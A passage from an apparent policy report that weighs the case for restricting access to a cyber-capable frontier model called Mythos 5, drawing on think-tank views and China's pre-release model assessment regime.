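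The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors could draw money and attention away from such repairs. CEPA, a Washington think tank, goes further and calls the June ban irrelevant, since much of the software in use has exploitable flaws whichever model finds them. The AI-run attacks seen so far partly support this view, because they have relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords. But Woodward and Rogoyski also think the best models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, giving defenders a few months' head start with Mythos 5 is valuable, and cutting off defenders in allied countries loses part of that benefit.

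The argument for restriction is stronger where defences take years to build, as they might against an engineered pathogen, and where few developers have the capability. It also depends on China, because a control that binds only American companies would not cover Chinese companies, the main source of public weights. China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to its public, and more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. It therefore has officials who could in principle review a model before release. So far, it has let its companies publish the weights of models that compete with the American ones Washington is trying to restrict.
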